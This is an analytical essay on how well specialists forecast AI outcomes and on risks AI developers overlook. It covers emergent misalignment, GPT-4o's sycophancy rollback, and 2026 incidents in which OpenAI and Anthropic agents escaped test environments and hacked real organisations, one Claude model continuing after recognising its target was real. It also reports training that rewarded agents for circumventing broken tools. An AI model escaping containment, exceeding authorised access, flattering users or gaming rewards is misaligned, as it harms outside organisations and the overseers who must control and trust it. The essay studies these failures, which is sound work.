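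In a later experiment, forecasters overrated AI. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models. All three tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with language models, so the models gave no detectable help.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions beforehand from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median superforecaster predicted that 16% of the group with language models would succeed, and the median virologist predicted 40%, with the biosecurity experts in between. The superforecasters were closest to the actual result, and the virologists, who do such work for a living, were furthest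 from it.

None of these gaps is statistically significant by the usual standard. A difference as large as the one between virologists and everyone else would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, and for superforecasters and experts the figure was 24%. The list of top forecasters also hints at a difference between groups. The 15 most accurate people across 12 questions were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, virologists would be absent from the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. Patterns like this are easy to find by searching the data, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

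If the virologists really were worse forecasters, a likely reason is that they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. They thought 30% of novices would succeed using only the internet. That would be a real blind spot, since people without their training judged the difficulty more accurately.

In the two virology studies, forecasters underestimated how well a model would answer questions about laboratory work, then overestimated how much a model of about the same generation would help a beginner do that work. These results are more compatible than they seem, because they measure different things. AI developers are well placed to predict how well a model will answer questions. How much it helps a beginner depends on the beginner's manual skill, patience and ability to ask the right question, and nobody in either study had much experience of predicting that.

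### A result that surprised the specialists

AI safety researchers have had trouble predicting the results of experiments on AI models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave a language model extra training on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

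Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Asking before publication was sensible because people who have heard a result tend to feel that they knew it all along.

Ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so they can't be converted into Brier scores, and there was no group of laypeople for comparison. It is easy to say afterwards that someone who pictures a model as a sort of person might have expected that teaching it one kind of dishonesty would encourage others. Unless outsiders would have predicted the result, the episode shows ignorance that both groups shared, not a blind spot among specialists. It does show that the effects of a small amount of training can badly surprise specialists, so their failure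 to foresee a danger is only weak evidence that the danger is absent.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the most quoted failed forecast in this dispute. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that neural networks would outdo them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

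Hinton was right about the part closest to his own work, since neural networks did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, such as tumours in mammograms. He was wrong about how soon this would matter and, above all, about what a radiologist's job involves. Radiologists also compare scans with a patient's history, advise surgeons, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. A hospital manager could have explained this to him, so the case fits Cantrill's argument.

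As evidence about Hinton's other forecasts, or about AI researchers in general, it is worth very little. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten predictions at 90% confidence should expect to get one wrong, and critics will remember that one. Collections of failures have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger lists five predictions that have come due, and only one came true, but its compilers set out to record the "loudest" predictions about AI, and people are seldom loud about modest ones. One of the misses was Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, the company he runs, it had nearly got there by the following May. That is a miss, and a rather different one from being wrong about the direction. (Programmers' forecasts of how much AI speeds up their own work are a separate matter, which researchers have tested by experiment.)

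### From benchmarks to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the short-term questions did not agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero for AI and for every other danger. The participants' accuracy varied little and only 38 questions had come due, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but nobody can currently say that the better forecasters favor one side on extinction risk.

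Scoring the extinction forecasts directly will not separate the two groups much either. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will get 0.00001. The gap between the groups' scores on the Olympiad question is more than a hundred times as large.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well these systems do on less traditional questions, including what would happen if some condition held. Most questions about catastrophe are of that kind.

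The short-term record bears on whether AI will have the capabilities a catastrophe would require. Most forecasters have expected new capabilities to arrive later than they did, and in 2022 superforecasters expected them later than experts did. Anyone who gave a low estimate of the danger because they thought AI was far off should therefore have raised it by now. LEAP's median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

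But some people expected capable AI and still thought catastrophe unlikely, and the benchmark results give them no reason to change their minds. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and had them try to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

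Forecasts of lesser harms can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Getting this right would show some skill at predicting what people do with AI, which is more relevant to catastrophe than predicting a mathematics score. But it is still a forecast about fraud, for which there are decades of figures.

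## Experiments on how well programmers judge their own software and tools

Programmers know their own code and everyday tools far better than they know how to forecast fraud or extinction. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how well programmers judge that code and those tools. The experiments found many errors that programmers repeated and missed. These errors count as blind spots only if people in other positions can see them, and few of the researchers tested anyone else.

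### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One way to make software more reliable is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and go with the majority. This works well if the programmers make different mistakes. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same run is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

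Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to fire an interceptor at a missile, which was a small part of the job that Parnas thought nobody could ever trust software to do. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been run on several million.

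The students had done well. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. One program failed 323 times and another, written at the other university, failed 936 times, so they should have failed together about 0.3 times:

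1,000,000 × (323/1,000,000) × (936/1,000,000) ≈ 0.3

In fact they failed together 323 times. Whenever the first program failed, so did the other.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0° if the other two points are on the same side and 180° if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused any of the shared faults they had examined.

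Goldman's warning about counting experts mainly concerned people who follow each other, but these students worked alone and their errors still coincided. When several programmers agree that a system is safe, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, even if none of them copied another.

Taking the majority answer from several versions of a program still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single version failed about 700 times per million cases on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed about once per million.

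Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist who promoted the method, and some of his former students. These critics blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. Their better answer was a NASA study of 20 versions from four universities, whose programmers had used a method close to the one the critics recommended. It reached the same conclusion, and one of the critics had worked on it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail.

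The students made the same mistakes as each other and didn't catch them in their own testing. It's less clear whether people in other positions would have noticed, because Knight and Leveson didn't ask any. A geometry teacher would probably have spotted the missing 180°, given a plain description of what the program did. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. But the student who had done the most work on software of this kind still made several of the shared mistakes.

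The question matters in practice again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. If one AI model writes all the versions, they may well share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

### Which engineers make the same errors

A team might avoid shared mistakes by recruiting different kinds of people. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers write programs that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from information typical of a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university course, and about 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

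Errors clustered by group, especially by gender. Two men's programs tended to be wrong about the same people, so averaging their predictions helped less than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two programs have errors of typical size s, and the correlation between the errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 10 points. Averaging then reduces the error to only 9.5 points if r is 0.8, but to 7.7 points if r is 0.2.

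Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence for the common assumption that women and members of minorities would write less biased programs. The main cause of biased predictions was biased data. Engineers given training data from an unrepresentative sample of people wrote more biased programs than engineers given representative data, regardless of who the engineers were.

The women in this experiment were engineers too, so the experiment can't show what non-programmers would add. It does suggest that a group's shared errors can go unnoticed inside the group and partly cancel out when others join, even if the newcomers are no better individually. Telling engineers about the problem had less effect. A simple reminder about bias made predictions more accurate, but mostly by making them less erratic. Another group got the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.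 Those who understood the paper reduced the bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

### Faster or slower with AI

Programmers can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, the evaluator that times AI models on software tasks. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers chose 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

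The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 37 minutes |
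| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, AI cut task time by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. By February 2026, METR had concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially and that this kind of trial could no longer reliably measure the speedup (*February 2026 progress report*).

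The programmers in the first trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. After months of work, they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. That mistake is more relevant to judging AI risk than the slowdown itself, and they were still mistaken even if newer models save programmers time.

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. In the follow-up, they also had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall.

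The programmers probably misjudged AI's effect on their speed because they couldn't compare the same task with and without it. Each did about 15 different tasks, some with AI and some without, so a 19% difference would have been easy to miss. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed.

Outsiders made this error too, so it does not qualify as a blind spot. Their predictions were further off than the programmers' own, even though the researchers had described the trial to them in detail and offered money for accuracy. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, did no better than the economists. The researchers didn't ask laypeople. Random assignment and recorded times exposed the error, and someone who can't program could read those records. METR still warns that programmers' own estimates of their gains can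 be quite unreliable, so when an AI company's staff report how much faster AI has made them, it is worth asking whether anyone timed them.

### Code that feels secure

Misjudging the security of code is more serious than misjudging one's own speed, because it puts other people's data at risk. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people short programming tasks involving security. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without AI.

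In one task, participants had to add a person's name and age to a database. If a program pastes whatever the user types into a database command, an attacker can type a command instead of a name. This mistake, called SQL injection, is among the best known in computer security. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant made it, compared with one of the 14 without. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analysed, but on every task they rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure answers.

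The groups were small, and two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Across all tasks, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Other experiments from those years had milder results. In one, with 58 students, Codex increased serious security bugs by at most 10%, and in another, with 25 participants, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved security on the more complex problems.

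Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers, whose results are better evidence than those of students. Each developer did one task with Copilot and one without. The two tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program count the unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's permission. The developers were told beforehand that the researchers would check their code for security.

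None of the working programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the first task, no program checked that the server's certificate, its proof of identity, belonged to the server the program was trying to reach, so an attacker with a certificate for another server could have impersonated the right one. Most of the developers didn't realise anything was wrong. After each task, they rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely, and they disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases.

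Copilot had no significant effect on security or on these ratings. It did help developers finish the Gmail task, where 20 of the 22 with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. Perry and colleagues' results suggested that AI makes programmers feel falsely secure, but the professionals felt falsely secure even when they didn't use Copilot.

The developers all left security holes and mostly failed to notice them, which is the closest these experiments come to showing a blind spot. Two security researchers who checked the code separately agreed almost completely on its faults. The standard was strict, and freelancers on a two-hour job for 100 Australian dollars may take less care than they would with their own product. But these developers knew that security counted and still thought their code was secure.

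The people who saw the holes were also programmers, but they specialized in security and noticed what ordinary programmers missed. A layperson would not have seen the holes in the code but could have asked Copilot to check its security. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened the saved conversations and added one more request: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices." Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the program allowed an outdated form of encryption, and 42% of the missing identity checks. It missed most of the faults in the Gmail task, so a specialist was still needed. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, likewise concludes that assistants leave gaps in security unless someone explicitly asks for it.

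### Charts of how a model decides

People who build AI models often use tools that chart how a model reaches its decisions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well model builders read these charts. The researchers trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the chart showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age.

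Eleven data scientists at a large technology company used one of two charting tools to explore the model. They found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and gave about half of them nonsensical charts, with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts about a person appeared to matter most. The people given these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready. Anyone who noticed that something was wrong and would have released the model anyway was negligent, rather than unable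 to see the problem. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

An outsider might have caught that problem, since you don't need to know programming to wonder why people would suddenly earn more at 38. The researchers didn't test this. Kaur (2024) later pointed to several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misread such tools and trusted them too much, so there is no reason to assume outsiders would have done better overall.

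### Whether programmers are just like everyone else

Many people overrate what they know, as the strongest opponents of genetically modified food did. Programmers who wrongly think their code is secure may just be making the same common error. To show that programmers are especially prone to it, an experiment would have to give other people the same material and find that they erred less often.

When Knight and Leveson asked the students who wrote the interceptor programs how reliable their programs were, 21 gave a figure. Fifteen of them put it at 98% or lower, although every program turned out to be more than 99% reliable. Some may have been estimating the chance that their program had no faults at all, which is a harder standard. Psychologists have often found that people overrate themselves on hard tasks and underrate themselves on easy ones. The programmers fit this pattern quite well,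 since the students were too modest about a task at which nearly all of them succeeded, and the professionals were too confident about writing secure code, which none of them managed.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI, which the other experiments did not do. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in words, another just described each move, and the third displayed numbers.

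The numbers were scores that the robot had learned for each possible action, and it always took the action with the highest score. They showed which action had scored highest, but not why. Both groups trusted them more than was justified. One participant without an AI background, quoted in Lahaye's lecture slides *Explainable AI* (2024), explained, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." People with an AI background thought they could do more with numbers, for example if the robot failed. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) reports that they saw diagnostic value in the numbers even when the meaning was unclear.

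The group with an AI background was more inclined to trust the numbers too much. This is some evidence that training in AI can make a common error worse, and general overconfidence does not explain the difference. But it is weak evidence of a blind spot specific to AI specialists, because people without the training made the error too. Adding those people to a panel of AI specialists might have reduced the panel's trust in the numbers a little, but it would not have added anyone who reliably avoided the error.

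## Risks that AI developers have overlooked in practice

Evidence about what AI developers overlook at work comes from interviews, surveys, accounts of things that went wrong, and the documents they publish with their models. It is messier than laboratory evidence, because in a laboratory researchers choose the task and know the right answer.

### What developers write about their own models

Developers who share a model often publish a model card with it, a document that describes the model's uses, limits and risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as they stood in July 2024. They searched for sections on risk, had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each risk into a short phrase, and removed the repeats by computer and then by hand. Very little was left:

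- 461,181 model cards
- 64,116 with a section on risks or limitations
- 9,668 with anything substantive in that section
- 2,863 distinct risks

Only about one card in 48 contained any information about risk. In most of the empty risk sections, the developer had left the template's request for details in place and added nothing. The share of cards with a risk section also fell, from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024.

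Some developers warned of specific problems, such as a model struggling with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), while others wrote vaguely that their model "makes mistakes".

Rao and colleagues compared the cards with a list of 967 risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had gathered from published frameworks, and with the AI Incident Database, which held 869 cases of real harm or failure, mostly from news reports. The table breaks down each collection by type of risk. The MIT figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.

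| Kind of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

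Rao and colleagues point out that the developers' main concerns, in the first row, account for over half of the incidents. The three subjects that researchers stress more than the news does (the last three rows) account for only 14%. That makes developers look like the better judges, but it sets the developers' most common concerns against the researchers' most unusual ones. Another way to compare them is to take the smaller of the two shares in each row and add them up, which measures how far a list overlaps with the incidents:

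developers: 51 + 4 + 10 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 71% at most

researchers: 40 + 17 + 6 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 77%

The researchers' list now matches the incidents slightly better, by six points. But dividing the first row into bias and technical failure might lower their figure, and GPT-4o's sorting agreed with people's for only about five risks in six, so a gap this small doesn't clearly show that either group's list is the better match.

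Rao and colleagues also conclude that both researchers and developers overlook malicious use. This seems harsh on the researchers, who gave it 17%, compared with 22% of incidents. Developers gave it only 4%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents. In one, criminals used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer of a video-generating model had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is accurate but gives little idea of what to prevent.

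A developer can leave a risk off a model card without having overlooked it, so what Rao and colleagues call a blind spot may not be one. A card is mainly advice to people who want to use the model, and its writer may know that criminals could use it too. Many of the writers are hobbyists who adapted someone else's model and copied its card. The comparison counted copied text every time it appeared, so one company's paragraph about bias could count thousands of times. Also, 62% of the models were language models, whereas fake videos come from other kinds.

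The incident records favor events that make the news, such as a fake video of a politician, and mostly miss gradual harms, such as a slow decline in the quality of people's jobs. They also stop in January 2025. Fewer than 1% of the recorded incidents involved an AI pursuing its own goals, and developers mentioned that danger about as rarely. This match is not evidence that developers gave the danger the right amount of attention, because an unprecedented catastrophe would not appear in the records until it happened.

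### Hostile users and ordinary ones

The largest companies test their models before release and publish some of the results in reports. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten of these reports, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and found 23 tests for bias and discrimination. In 17 of the tests, the testers assumed that the user was hostile, tried to provoke a biased answer, or started from something openly harmful such as hate speech.

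A model that has learned to refuse every hateful request can still produce stereotypes when a request is harmless. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for jokes about a Muslim man in a wheelchair, and the model is supposed to decline. A teacher is more likely to ask for a story about a star pupil who helps a struggling one. When researchers made a similar request, a model named the star pupil John and the struggling one Maria, and wrote that Maria had recently moved from Mexico.

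People who wrote cards on Hugging Face rarely mentioned malicious users, while companies mostly imagined such users when testing for bias, so developers don't all neglect the same things. The companies may run tests that they don't publish, and the review covers only bias. Academics and journalists found the faults that Shieh and Monroe-White compare with the companies' tests, which shows the value of outside scrutiny, with or without programming skill.

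Most developers build products on large models that others have trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers and surveyed 86. Survey respondents rated the importance of eight safety concerns from 1 to 5. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying on a system too much, was rated lowest, at 4.21, but it played a part in 30.9% of 874 incidents, for example when an employer automated layoffs without anybody checking the decisions. The highest-rated concern, at 4.56, was the content of the data used to adapt a model, which played a part in only 7.6% of the incidents.

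The contrast is weaker than it looks. The top-ranked and bottom-ranked risks differ by only 0.35 of a point, and 81% of the developers rated unintended use as very or extremely important. News reports also tend to describe a biased answer rather than the bad data that caused it. Developers who worry about data may therefore be worrying about the cause of incidents that the database classifies under another category.

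Collecting users' feedback about safety was the least common safety practice in the survey, and about one developer in eight said they never did it. Developers who don't ask how customers use a product will have trouble discovering uses they never intended.

The 86 respondents came from a site that pays people to answer surveys, and about half had built five or fewer AI products, so they may not be typical. Gao and colleagues also treated superintelligence as outside the scope of their interviews, so their results don't show whether developers overlook that danger.

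### Harm as someone else's job

Developers can be slow to learn what their products do. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who built commercial products with machine learning and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They found that teams often learned a product was treating some people unfairly only when customers complained or journalists wrote about it.

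For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a neglected problem with the data causes trouble much later. Collecting and labelling data carefully brought less prestige than building models, so people put less effort into it.

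David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions that ethical guidelines raise. The engineers often thought these questions lay outside their power or responsibility. Each of them built one module, which other people would combine with others into a product the engineer might never see. For example, an engineer who writes a program to detect faces doesn't know whether it will end up in a camera or a police database. The engineer can reasonably feel that the buyer should worry about how it is used, but the buyer may assume that the engineer has already done so.

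All three studies describe AI work before ChatGPT, but the same attitude appears in more recent interviews. Of the 18 developers Gao and colleagues interviewed, eight relied on their model suppliers to follow safe practices. One described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility. But leaving a judgement to others can also be sensible. Another developer, who worked with sensitive customer data, consulted the legal or compliance team and stopped if they said no, because "I'm not an expert in that field".

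The chain of suppliers has also become more complicated. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that offers employees mental health support. A worker types that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches their recent messages about deadlines, a second company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a third component produces a crisis response. The result is a formal report to the employer about a moment of stress. Each component may have done what its maker intended, so testing them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

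The example is invented, and Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such things happen, but they make a useful point. People usually see only the part of the system they manage, and someone who examines the finished product can tell that the result is bad but not which part caused it. The worker in the example wouldn't need to program to know at once that something had gone wrong, but would need engineers to find out where.

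### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

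OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks happened. During post-training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several measures. The update added a new measure, based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A simplified version, with one measure for quality and one for approval, would be:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

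Suppose a model is trained on a weighted average of scores for quality and approval. To use invented figures, an honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If that weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The model can therefore learn flattery even if nobody at the company wants it to. OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the measure that had been keeping flattery in check.

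Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial also relied on users' approval, so it was likely to favour the same fault that the training had introduced. Its other tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and deliberate misuse. None of its release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

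Some of OpenAI's in-house testers, who were experienced in designing how models behave, said that an updated model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

The measurements missed more than the testers did. Still, OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and points out that relying on an impression feels risky when nearly all the scores look good. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, OpenAI had more reason to overrule them.

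Programming skill wouldn't have helped much with this decision, because the model's fault was flattery, which people who can't code also notice. OpenAI also admitted that it had not paid much attention to how many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This use made flattery far more dangerous than it would be in a tool for writing spreadsheets. The company promised to block future releases based on people's impressions of a model's behavior, even when the measurements looked good.

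### Test environments that people thought were sealed

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This was safe only if the agents could not reach real systems, and both companies assumed the agents couldn't.

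In its first statement about the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". OpenAI already had reasons to doubt this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the alarm to the agents and decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and they also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

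In August, OpenAI published a report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face, the same day that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their analysis (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had also found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round broken tools in unintended ways, so it may have been teaching them the behaviour that the test environment was supposed to contain.

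As with GPT-4o, somebody noticed that something was wrong and the company carried on. To judge the people on call fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. Even if nearly all of them had, stopping might have been right. It is worth stopping a test when:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the alarm is serious, L is the number of working hours lost if it is, and c is the number lost by stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that one alarm in 100 is serious, that a break-in would lose 1,000 hours, and that stopping loses 5. The expected loss from ignoring an alarm is 10 hours, which is more than 5, so the staff should stop, even though stopping will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. Estimating p takes technical knowledge, but estimating L means thinking about what a break-in would do to other people, and a security engineer may be no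 better at that than the people who would have to clean up afterwards.

Anthropic made a simpler mistake, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It told its models they had no internet access, and believed this itself. But the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew. This resembles what Widder and Nafus heard from engineers, since each company saw its own part and nobody had checked how the parts fit together.

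Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. One model recognised that it was probably attacking a real company and carried on, while the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

The assumption about internet access was part of a broader assumption that a test containing only made-up companies could do little harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large effort to strengthen the company's defences that spring, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. But "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that other firms ran. For those, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the environment.

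Anthropic's earlier system cards (the safety reports that accompany major models) had also described both tendencies that it now blamed for the models' part in the incidents: explaining away evidence that conflicts with the model's assumptions, and taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. So the company knew that its models could behave recklessly and that they could hack, but it did not make sure that they were contained.

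The failure to foresee how far agents would go is better described as shared ignorance than as a blind spot of developers, though other mistakes may have been blind spots. Hardly anyone seems to have expected it, including developers, independent evaluators and a government laboratory. One of the outside investigators of the OpenAI case wrote an essay, published by Planned Obsolescence, entitled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in a test of its own, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

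The failure to check the environments is closer to a blind spot. Meta reported a similar incident soon afterwards, so at least three companies had trouble keeping agents away from real systems during tests. Some outsiders, such as the security researcher Franziska Roesner, criticised the lack of standard safeguards, but only after the break-ins made the problem much easier to see. Her expertise was also technical, so the case supports consulting security specialists more than consulting people who can't program. A non-programmer could have asked whether anybody had tested that the internet was off, but would have needed to know to ask this.

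### Faults that developers find and publish themselves

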